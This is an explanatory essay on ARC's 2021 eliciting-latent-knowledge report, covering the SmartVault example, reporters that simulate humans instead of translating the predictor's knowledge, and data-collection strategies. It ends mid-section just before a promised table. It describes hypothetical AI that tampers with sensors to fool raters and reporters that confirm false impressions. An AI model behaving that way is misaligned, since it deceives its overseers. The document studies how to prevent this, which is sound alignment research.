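# Data-collection strategies in ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

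## The SmartVault problem and why human labels fall short

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people who trained it can't check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in detail and tried a series of solutions in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano founded. In *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the post that announced the work, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied a closely related question for years, as ARC acknowledges.

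### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond, a camera that watches the diamond, and many actuators, which are devices that can act on the room. Used in the right combination, the actuators can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so they train an AI to do it.

The main part of this AI is a predictor, which takes an initial stretch of video and a plan for the actuators and predicts the video that would follow. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. A search procedure then considers many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best rating. This design is useful because people only need to recognize a good result when they see one and don't have to understand the plan.

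Human raters judge each plan by its predicted video. Suppose one plan lets a thief walk out with the diamond and leaves a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. Its predicted video shows a diamond on a pedestal and earns the same rating as a real success. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping a skilled thief, the search will tend to settle on a plan that does so. This requires no malice from the AI, since the search ranks plans only by how their videos look. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and said it might be a long time coming.

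The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that defeats all the sensors at once. Also, an owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

ARC looks instead to the predictor. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must account for the picture in front of the lens. If nothing in its computation reflected the picture, it would predict an empty pedestal. In that sense it "knows" about the fake. This knowledge is latent because it helps produce the predicted video but doesn't appear in it. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and count on an honest answer, they could reject the plan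 without learning how the trick worked.

### Training a reporter on easy cases

To make such questions possible, ARC adds a second part to the model, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and is trained to answer questions in ordinary language. This training needs correct answers, but people who label the data by watching the video would often be wrong in the cases that matter most.

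The baseline strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault in ways simple enough that a person who sees the video and the actions can tell what happened. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label these cases, and the reporter learns from the labels. The hope is that it will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI takes over the actuators.

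ARC finds this plausible at first glance. The predictor already has to work out what is going on, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano had described the same approach earlier in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. From years of conversations, he had the impression that a large share of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some version of it to work. He worried that a model could also naturally learn to predict what a human would answer.

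### Bayes nets and the two reporters

To make the worry precise, ARC models the predictor's inner workings simply, as a Bayes net. This is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it.

A small Bayes net for the vault could have four variables: whether a robber gets in, whether the diamond is in the room, whether a fake picture hangs in front of the camera, and whether the video shows a diamond. Arrows run from the robber to the diamond and the picture, and from those two to the video. If, to use invented numbers, a robber gets in on one day in a hundred, always takes the diamond, and leaves a picture one time in ten, there are three possible worlds.

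| World | Probability | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|
| No robber, diamond in the room | 0.990 | A diamond |
| Robber, diamond gone, no picture | 0.009 | An empty pedestal |
| Robber, diamond gone, picture in place | 0.001 | A diamond |

Inference means crossing out the worlds that don't fit what one has observed and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Someone who sees a diamond on the video crosses out the middle row. The chance that the diamond is gone is then 0.001 divided by 0.991, or about 0.1%. A realistic net has too many variables to list every world, so a real system would have to approximate.

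ARC assumes that the predictor works by doing inference in a very large Bayes net. Given the first part of the video and the actions, it infers everything else, including the rest of the video. ARC assumes that the human who labels the data also uses a Bayes net, made of human concepts. The human sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers questions by looking at the relevant variables.

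ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into values for the variables in the human's net and answers from those. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to match.

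ARC fears a reporter called the human simulator, which uses only the first video, the actions and the predicted second video. It runs the human's own inference on them to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. It ignores everything else the predictor has inferred.

Suppose a plan that no human could follow ends with the diamond gone and a picture in front of the camera lens. Given the plan, the predictor's Bayes net assigns a probability close to one that the diamond is gone, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. The human can't understand the plan, so the human's Bayes net still puts that probability at 0.1%, and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

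Christiano had put the same contrast into formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. Let *q* be a question, *ω* the observations, *P* the human's probabilities over states *s* of the world, and *P′* the AI's probabilities over its own states *s′*. Let *c* be the map that turns the AI's states into the human's. The two ways of answering are then:

- honest answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *ω*)))
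- human's answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *ω*))

In his example, a real cat in the room and a hacked camera showing a cat are different states in the AI's model, and *c* distinguishes them. Answering from the video loses this distinction because the video is the same in both cases. Predicting the human's answer also doesn't require *c*, so if *c* is complicated, copying the human may be simpler to learn.

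### Why the labels cannot decide

In every training case, the human observer gets the answer right, so the direct translator and the human simulator both give the same answer as the label. They therefore have the same loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. A million more labels of the same kind wouldn't change that. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network step by step, a procedure called gradient descent. Which reporter it produces depends on which kind of function gradient descent tends to find when two do equally well.

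ARC argues only that nothing in the baseline strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it. If training did produce it, the search would again favor plans that fool a human, and the reporter's answers would now confirm the false impression.

### How ARC decides that a strategy has failed

The argument so far is one round of what ARC describes as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, here the baseline. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, here one where the AI and the human reason with different Bayes nets. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker names a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world makes no sense and demand more detail to check it for contradictions. If the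 breaker's case holds, the builder needs a new strategy.

A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the diamond is clearly gone, but this is ambiguous if someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon over many years. The method of the theft can be as obscure as the breaker likes, because people still understand what it means for the diamond to be gone. In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Cotra gave the example of a robber who uses some novel technology that no human could follow even with an explanation.

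ARC has no formal definition of "know," the least precise word in this standard. Christiano and colleagues use informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and so improves the model's predictions. This is enough for the vault, since a predictor that ignored the picture would get the video wrong. A subtler strategy might one day fail only where people could disagree about what the model knew, and ARC would count that as progress.

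ARC also requires a solution to be competitive with the unaligned benchmark, the AI one would train with no attempt at honesty, which here is the SmartVault without a reporter. An honest version must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and predict about as well when nobody is asking it questions. If it didn't, people would have strong incentives to build the dishonest one. This requirement rules out some solutions that would otherwise work, such as spending a thousand times the training budget on checking.

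The most demanding part of the standard is that a single plausible failure rules out a strategy, however unlikely that failure is. ARC's main reason is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to find another. A second, practical reason is that thinking up one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how the algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can assess many ideas on paper in the time it takes to test one.

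Many people have told Christiano that his task is impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. In the ARC report, he gives perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. Under the worst-case standard, a counterexample shows that a strategy could fail but gives little indication of how often it would. ARC in effect accepts this limit, since its researchers would still use several of the imperfect methods they had rejected if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many different reporters with these methods and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering.

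Another objection is that no real AI reasons by doing inference in one large Bayes net. Trained networks are messy mixtures of rules of thumb, special-purpose tricks and methods nobody has a name for. Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that a strategy meant for the worst case must also work on an AI that does reason this way, since such an AI is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. They also expect messy systems to do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and think it would be odd for a method to succeed on a real network but fail on a pure Bayes net. This last point is an intuition, which Christiano supports in *My research methodology* by noting that he knows of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. ARC does allow that a method that fails at a billion parameters in a pure Bayes net might work up to a trillion in a real system.

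### The assumption that labels contain no errors

So far, ARC has deliberately assumed that all the human labels are correct. Real labelers make mistakes, and systematic mistakes would make training actively favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that in 20 of 10,000 labeled cases, a good glass copy has replaced the diamond and the labelers always mistake it for the real one. The human simulator predicts these mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator answers correctly and matches only 9,980. Random mistakes do less harm because neither reporter can predict them.

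Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised this difficulty before, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. His example is a system that learns to recognize strawberries from labels, which a person gives by looking at an object and pressing a button. The strawberry affects the label through the person's eyes and judgment, so the best predictor of the label is whatever makes the person press the button.

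Christiano and colleagues set labeling errors aside because they see several ways to reduce them. One is to penalize an answer only when a human is confident that some other answer is clearly better. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. They also expect that a training method that favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favor it with a small enough number of errors. Reducing errors would not fix the baseline strategy, which can produce the human simulator even from perfect labels.

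Better data can therefore help only if it includes situations where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree and someone knows the right answer. An observer who has only the video and the actions can't provide those labels. Someone who planned the tampering might be able to, and so might people who have AI help or who have adopted a better model of the world.

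## Labels from a human operator, alone and with AI help

In ARC's first attempt at better data, a trusted person takes over the SmartVault's actuators and tries to fool other people, who see only the video and the actions. The operator, rather than the observers, then supplies the labels by answering questions about what happened. Because the operator planned the trick, these labels can be correct even when every observer would be wrong.

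An operator can know more than equally clever observers because they think in a different order. The operator starts from a goal, such as disabling the camera, looks for an idea that would achieve it, and then picks actions to carry it out, whereas an observer starts from a video and a list of actions and has to guess what the actions were for. The operator is therefore unusually well informed about the few variables that the idea involves. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all humans share one Bayes net. If people in fact know different things, ARC would collect labels from many of them, each for the cases they understand.

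### One software flaw in a hundred

ARC's example is a camera whose software has 100 flaws that a human could think of if they went looking. The operator comes up with flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer who suspects an attack thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, and sees no sign that anyone has used them. The observer could have recognized flaw 9 but never thinks of it, and so concludes that nobody tampered with the camera.

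The human simulator that defeated the baseline strategy copies this observer, so it now loses points. As an invented example, suppose the observer checks three flaws at random each time and finds the one the operator used in 3 cases out of 100. Over 1,000 cases of tampering, a reporter that copies the observer will contradict the operator's label about 970 times. The direct translator does much better, losing points only when the predictor also fails to detect the operator's trick.

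Christiano and colleagues point out that the number of things an operator might have thought of is generally exponentially large, so the observer's job is harder than a list of 100 flaws suggests. In their example, one person can make up a text and encrypt it in moments, while an identical person who sees only the result would take exponentially long to work out the text. So an operator should easily be able to produce cases that an equally intelligent observer gets wrong.

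### A reporter that searches harder than the observer

The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer. Everything the operator knows about flaw 9 is already in the human Bayes net, and if the operator explained the plan, the observer could understand it. A reporter that did perfect inference in that net would be like an observer who checks every video for signs of all 100 flaws. It would detect that the actions exploit flaw 9 and give the same answer as the operator.

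No real system can do perfect inference, as the encrypted text shows, so ARC settles for a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, given the predicted video. This reporter will sometimes make mistakes, but they would count against it in training only if the direct translator got the same cases right. ARC argues that no such cases exist.

In ARC's argument, the operator has hacked the camera, so the video will look normal. If the predictor correctly forecasts that video, it must have identified the flaw the operator used. ARC says a reporter doing its best with the human Bayes net will then identify the flaw too, so both it and the direct translator give the right answer. If the predictor has not recognized the tampering, the direct translator has no knowledge of it to translate, so it is wrong too. The operator's label gives the direct translator no advantage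 in either case.

The first half of this argument is weaker, because the predictor might find a flaw quickly using its own concepts, while a search for the same flaw using human concepts takes far longer. The best-effort reporter would then miss cases that the direct translator gets right. ARC acknowledges subtleties here and returns to them when it considers penalizing reporters for the computation they use. The builder would need cases that are hard to work out in human terms but that the predictor has solved. Encryption alone doesn't provide them, because the predictor might also be unable to decrypt a well-encrypted message.

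If no such cases turn up in training, training doesn't rule out the best-effort reporter, which fails once the vault's AI knows something that no human does. ARC imagines an attack that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors. The attack relies on physical principles that humans don't understand, and it happens under conditions that look innocuous to a person. The human Bayes net contains nothing that corresponds to these principles, so searching it more thoroughly doesn't help. The direct translator would report the tampering, because the predictor has inferred it.

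The table compares the three reporters on the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera.

| Case | Copy of the observer | Best-effort inference in the human Bayes net | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: clumsy tampering that everyone notices | Right | Right | Right |
| Training: operator uses flaw 9, predictor recognizes it | Usually wrong | Right | Right |
| Training: operator uses a flaw that the predictor misses | Usually wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
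| After training: AI uses the transistor effect | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A builder might object that a reporter trained on operators' labels should learn that whoever chose the actions knows what they do. Christiano and colleagues respond that a human operator who found the actions in the transistor attack would probably have done so by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as any observer. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer would then simulate someone who has no idea that anything is wrong. ARC grants that a lucky accident is not really the most likely explanation for such actions. But the training data would contain nothing so improbable, and ARC thinks a model could easily generalize by assuming an accident. A reporter that did look for the most likely explanation might choose a worse one, such as that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent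 AI is now making the decisions.

### AI assistants that extend human understanding

The transistor attack succeeds because the human Bayes net lacks a piece of physics, which ARC's second strategy is meant to add. Individuals extend their understanding by reading, studying and considering arguments, and humanity as a whole does so by making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. ARC calls all of this "doing science". Without help, humanity might not keep pace with an AI that learns extremely quickly, so ARC would have AI assistants automate as much of this work as they can. A human would then operate the vault with the assistants' help and label the results.

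In the transistor case, the assistants would discover the effect and explain it to the operator, who would use it in an attack and label the outcome as tampering. A reporter that has only the original human Bayes net would get this label wrong no matter how well it reasoned, but the direct translator would get it right.

An obvious worry is that the assistants might themselves be dangerously misaligned. Researchers have made several proposals for training assistants that people can trust:

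- In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them decides which is right.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants and combines their answers. The combined answers then serve to train a stronger assistant, and the process repeats.
- Recursive reward modeling, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, builds a hierarchy of models that score an AI's work. Higher-level models supervise the lower ones, and human judgment ultimately grounds the whole hierarchy.

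ARC very loosely summarizes these proposals as training AI only on tasks that people can repeatedly break into smaller subtasks, until a human can check the smallest ones directly.

ARC says that these methods are not fully specified and face many possible problems, and that there may be no viable way to train such assistants safely. It then assumes that the methods work anyway, and that the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think that the most severe ones arise even in this optimistic case.

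Recent experiments on debate give the assumption partial support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. When two advisers argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, with 507 people in total. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again didn't help. Since the judges chose between two statements, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B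 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker AI judges whether a stronger model had solved coding and logic problems correctly. Adding an AI critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them.

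All these experiments test ARC's assumption that the assistants work. They don't address ARC's counterexample to the strategy, which applies even if the assistants do work.

### What the assistants add

In the discussion under ARC's announcement, a reader asked why AI helpers should change anything, since the reporter could still learn to say what a human with an AI helper believes.

ARC replied that the strategy would mainly work by making the help so good that people understand everything the predictor understands. The assisted human and the AI would then agree about what is happening, and a reporter that copied the human would be harmless. This depends on whether an AI understands things that people can't learn through debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling, and ARC guessed that it does.

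Even if the help falls short of that, it makes the bad reporter's job much harder. Each helper is as smart as the AI, so simulating a person together with several helpers would take more computation than the AI has. The bad reporter must instead rely on the best inference it can manage in a Bayes net that includes whatever people could learn in the time available for science. ARC said that this greatly narrows the range of cases in which the reporter misses tampering, and admitted that its counterexample is less obvious here.

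The same discussion covers how much computation the helpers would get. ARC often imagined giving them 10 to 100 times more computation time, because it thought the reporter would probably need only a small fraction of the predictor's training data. As an invented example, if the predictor trains on 100 million examples and the reporter on 10,000, using 100 times as much computation on each of the reporter's examples adds only 1% to the total.

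### Gradient descent against "doing science"

However, labels that take few resources to produce are not enough if training the assistants is resource-intensive. The assistants would have to give people all the predictor's knowledge in a form they can follow. ARC's counterexample is that this could take far more resources than training the predictor did.

Gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could understand the changes. People doing science improve their understanding through changes that make sense to them, even when AI makes the process faster and more thorough. Christiano and colleagues see no direct correspondence between these two kinds of change, and so no particular reason to expect both to yield the same knowledge for the same effort. For any given kind of knowledge, either one could take less effort.

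ARC illustrates this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes proteins fold into. ARC thinks it very plausible that training a model to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. ARC also imagines a future in which the best way to learn about biology is to train large networks to predict how biological systems behave. People could then have excellent predictions with no guarantee of understanding anything about the networks except that they predict well.

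The strategy would fail if it needed much more computation than the unaligned benchmark, because a solution is allowed only a little more. Ideally, the computation a solution needs would also grow more slowly than the benchmark's. If human science, even with automation, can't uncover everything the predictor knows within that limit, some of that knowledge will remain inaccessible to humans.

The bad reporter then does the best inference it can in the best Bayes net that people can reach and understand within the budget. ARC still calls this a human simulator, although the human it simulates is now very well informed. As far as people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. The assistants may well have taught people about the transistor effect, in which case this reporter would catch an attack that used it. It would miss an attack based on another fact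 that the predictor learned through gradient descent but people didn't learn in time. One exploitable fact of this kind is enough for the breaker, even if gradient descent isn't the more efficient way of learning in general.

ARC says only that the gap looks plausible on the surface. The AlphaFold comparison is an intuition, without measurements of the resources involved. A builder could defeat the counterexample with a good argument that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. To save the strategy, the humans would also have to do this within the budget. The builder could also win by catching the breaker in a contradiction. The breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a particular method, so the builder would have to show that these answers can't all be true. ARC did not see how a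 builder would do either.

The builder could also stop requiring that people reach their new picture of the world through steps they understand. If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use it themselves.

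## Imitative generalization: labels from humans who adopt a better model

In ARC's third strategy, people adopt a better model of the world before they label the data. Gradient descent searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the video best, a method called imitative generalization. A human operator with AI assistants then uses the changed net to run the SmartVault and label what happened. Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assume that it works and ask whether the strategy could still fail.

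The search may use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark takes. It returns the best Bayes net it can find within that budget, rather than a copy of the predictor's net. ARC hopes the resulting net will contain what the predictor learned through gradient descent.

### Where the method comes from

Christiano proposed the method in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name "imitative generalization". They were concerned about how neural networks generalize. Every learning method favors some patterns over others before it sees any data. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, calls this bias a prior over what the data will look like, and thinks a neural network's prior is much worse than a human's.

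In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labeled dog photos stands on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabeled set stand on grass. Two rules fit the labeled photos equally well: a photo shows a husky if the dog is large, fluffy and wolf-like, or a photo shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. A network may well learn the pixel rule and then misclassify the huskies on grass. People would find the pixel rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

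People could study a small labeled collection and then label the new photos themselves, but they can't study billions of examples. Imitative generalization therefore has a computer go through all the data, while people judge one proposed rule or one example at a time.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, Barnes explained why debate needs this addition. Some knowledge consists of rules of thumb supported mainly by having worked on all the training data. If a debater relies on such a rule, the judge can check it only by going through all that data, and would have to do so again for the next rule. Imitative generalization tests the rules against the data beforehand.

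### The objective and the training steps

Let *z* be a body of background information, such as a guide to dog breeds or a change to the human Bayes net. Let *D* be the training data, made up of inputs *x* and their correct labels *y*. The search looks for the *z* with the highest score:

score(*z*) = log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*

Both terms come from human judgment. The prior is how plausible people find *z* before they see the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability people would give to the label *y* for the input *x* if they took *z* to be true. In the vault example, *x* is the first stretch of video and the actions, and *y* is the video that follows.

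A later commentary, *Notes on learning the prior* (2022), derives the formula from Bayes' rule, P(*z* | *D*) = P(*D* | *z*) P(*z*) / P(*D*). The denominator is the same for every *z*, so it doesn't affect the choice of *z*. If the examples are independent, P(*D* | *z*) is a product with one factor for each example, and taking the logarithm turns this product into the sum above. The chosen *z* is therefore the one that people would think most probable if they could take in the whole dataset. For the huskies, the two rules have the same sum, so the choice depends on the human prior, which is higher for the wolf-like dog.

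People can't score every candidate by hand, so Barnes has networks learn to imitate their judgments:

1. People compare pairs of candidates and choose the more plausible one. They also judge how likely various labels are if a given *z* is true. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgment.
2. A search uses these networks to find the *z* with the highest score. As it reaches new kinds of *z*, people judge samples of them and the networks train again.
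3. People receive the winning *z* and use it to label a random sample of the new inputs.
4. A final network learns to imitate these labels and labels the remaining inputs.

Each network only has to imitate people on cases like its training cases. People generalize from snow to grass by applying the guide to the new photos. In ARC's strategy, the operator uses the winning *z* to run the vault and answer questions, and these answers become labels for the reporter.

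### Text or an annotated network

Christiano first described *z* as a few pages of text containing assumptions, forecasting models and estimates. To compete with a large neural network, *z* might have to be far longer. He considered texts of trillions of words, which another network would produce piece by piece as people and their AI assistants asked for each part.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to classify dog photos from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by doing arithmetic on individual pixels.

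She suggests that *z* could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 responds to dog ears. The blind person could then use the detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats without knowing how they work. But the network would fit the labeled photos just as well if a note wrongly described a snow detector as a husky detector. The human prior for that *z* should be low, because people could see that the supposed husky detector responds to snow whether or not it finds ears, a tail or a coat. However, nobody knows what notes would let people use, or even judge, everything that a large network has learned.

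Christiano later became less hopeful about compressing this knowledge and expected *z* would have to look much like the weights of a neural network. *Notes on learning the prior* reports a similar view from Geoffrey Irving, who came up with AI safety via debate, and asks whether the method in that case amounts to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Barnes had compared the method to "microscope AI", a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and use those insights without running the network on the task.

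### Whether people can judge a very large *z*

A reader of Barnes's explanation objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that nobody knows how to do it for a large collection of claims. The most direct reading of prior(*z*) is the probability that everything in *z* is true. If *z* contained 1,000 independent statements, each 99% certain, that probability would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. Real statements depend on one another, so people would also have to judge these dependencies, though they can think about only a few statements at once.

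*Notes on learning the prior* uses a four-sided die to show why judging a few statements at a time may not be enough. Its first set of statements is "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 2 or 3". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, but the three can't all be true. If we replace the third statement with "the result is 1", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but so are all three. Someone who checks only pairs can't tell the impossible set from the possible one. In a debate about whether to accept *z*, a dishonest debater could exploit this by citing only the pairs.

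Barnes replied that people don't have to calculate the prior. They only need to judge whether a change makes *z* more or less plausible, and AI can help them do that. She also argued that no better prior is available, because well-assisted people could adopt the network's prior if they trusted it more than their own. She didn't know how serious the difficulty would be in practice. Comparisons spare people from estimating tiny probabilities, but whether a new statement makes *z* more plausible can still depend on many of the statements already in *z*.

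### How the strategy beats the previous counterexample

The bad reporter that served as the counterexample to AI-assisted science uses only what people could learn through steps they understand. If imitative generalization works as ARC hopes, the operator's new net also contains facts that only gradient descent found. The operator can then build an attack that relies on one of these facts and correctly label the result as tampering. The direct translator would match this label, but the bad reporter would not.

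For this to work, the operator must still be able to say what happened in terms of diamonds and cameras.

### Ontology mismatch

ARC would like the search to improve the human Bayes net without changing its familiar parts. For example, people would gain a better account of transistors but keep their concepts of a diamond and a robber. But the objective rewards only plausibility and good predictions of the video. In the worst case, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video extremely well but not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

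This counterexample is an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts from which someone builds a model of the world. Some invented numbers show how the search could favor an alien net:

| Candidate *z* | Log prior | Fit to the data | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps familiar concepts | −50 | −1,000 | −1,050 |
| Uses alien concepts | −300 | −400 | −700 |

People find the alien candidate much less plausible, but it wins because it fits the data much better. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. Doubling the data would double the fit scores but leave the priors unchanged, so the alien candidate's lead would grow from 350 to 950. Multiplying the prior by any weight above 2.4 would make the familiar candidate win here, but people would then adopt the net that predicts less well, which might lack the facts that the strategy was meant to supply.

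The search could also keep the variables' names but change their meanings, which Christiano and colleagues think is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. Suppose the variable "diamond in the room" came to mean that a diamond will appear on the video. An operator who relied on it would label a successful theft as safe. Training on such labels would favor the human simulator over the direct translator.

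ARC illustrates a mismatch between human and AI models with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Three simple rules determine which cells are alive at the next step. The people in ARC's version can't see single cells, only the number of live cells in large blocks. They explain these counts with objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally, and call anything confusing "active" or "stable". The AI has learned the rules for cells, so its model contains no objects.

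A direct translator exists in this world, because each familiar object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells. To answer a question about the diagonal mover, the translator looks for its five-cell pattern at the right place and time. But this pattern isn't part of the three rules, so people who had only the rules would still have to find out which pattern corresponds to their object.

### Studying the net after the search

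Christiano and colleagues say this may not leave them stuck. People couldn't have found the net by doing science within the budget, but once they have it, they can examine it and watch how it produces its predictions.

ARC compares this to aliens simulating our world and giving us the program, a computer that can run it and software that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the simulation's rules on its own. With the program, people could watch themselves walk and talk, and look for the parts of the program that correspond to everyday things. This might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. If people could recognize it quickly, ARC could perhaps use their judgment to define a loss for training the reporter.

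ARC wants to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any Bayes net the breaker might choose, rather than just hope that they would. The procedure may be too slow to use in practice, as long as a team of people with AI help could complete it given enough time. ARC doesn't have such a procedure, or even a precise definition of a correct correspondence. Its informal idea is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A correct translation would go from the predictor's net to reality, and from there to the human net.

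One of ARC's examples shows why matching what people observe isn't enough. In it, people think that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while an AI knows about viruses. If ten people catch the flu at a party, ARC would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes such outbreaks and "miasma" is the people's word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, people might see the same pattern and blame miasma again, but the AI should answer that there was none. ARC wouldn't use this case against a strategy, since the idea of miasma is too vague to give clearly right answers.

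Without a way to recognize the right correspondence, people face the original problem again. They have a Bayes net that predicts very well and want to know what it implies about the diamond. They can label cases they understand and search for a reporter that matches the labels, but the search might return a human simulator.

Interpretability faces the same difficulty, because researchers have to decide which account of a network is correct. ARC is most worried about cases where the translation into human concepts is more complex than the predictor. A reporter could then invent the structure that researchers hope to find. The mislabeled snow detector is a simple example, and people can catch the error because they understand snow and huskies. A similar error would be much harder to catch in a network built from alien concepts.

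### Could AI share human concepts?

One objection is that AI may mostly use human concepts anyway. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible, but don't think anyone knows enough to be confident. They don't expect a clean mismatch in physics, such as an AI that thinks in terms of vibrating strings while people think in terms of particles. If one did occur, they think science might do better than gradient descent and the translation might be fairly easy to identify. An AI might also work at a higher level than people, and make long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that don't involve any individual's beliefs.

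ARC's main concern is a messier mismatch, in which people might not recognize the AI's concepts as concepts at all. The AI might mix its beliefs with rules about how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations. In 2021, ARC noted that researchers could recognize some of the computations in large language models but not many others, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. This is a reason for doubt, and although it doesn't show that the best model of a room would do without the concept of a diamond, the possibility is enough to count against the strategy under ARC's worst-case standard.

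Another hope is to use gradient descent to learn only narrow models, such as a model of transistors, and leave the rest of the human model of the world unchanged. ARC does not pursue this because it wants to handle the case where AI systems quickly build broad, incomprehensible models that are extremely useful.

One reader of the ARC report suggested making the AI share human concepts. Training would reward the predictor if researchers could easily find its neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors. ARC replied that the net that predicts best may be incomprehensible, so a predictor restricted to human concepts might predict too poorly to compete with the unaligned benchmark. ARC granted that the idea could work in practice if the loss in predictive performance were small and developers accepted it.

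The score itself is also hard to define. If it rewarded researchers for finding interesting neurons, training could produce neurons that only look interesting. A good enough measure of understanding might solve this, but ARC thought the approach would then depend mostly on interpretability advances that nobody had yet made. To guarantee that the restriction would not reduce performance, one would have to show that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs equally well.

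Another reader asked why the same objection about compute didn't rule out every other approach. ARC answered that the other approaches need extra compute only for the reporter, which should take little compute to train, and let the predictor keep whatever concepts work best.

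## Why ARC turned from better data to regularizers

Using a human operator and adding AI assistants both give the person who labels the data more knowledge. In both cases, the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates the better-informed labeler and therefore matches every label. Imitative generalization would avoid this counterexample only if people who adopted the new model could still say where the diamond is, and ARC could not guarantee that they could.

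The table shows which attacks each reporter would describe correctly, assuming that the predictor has recognized all of them.

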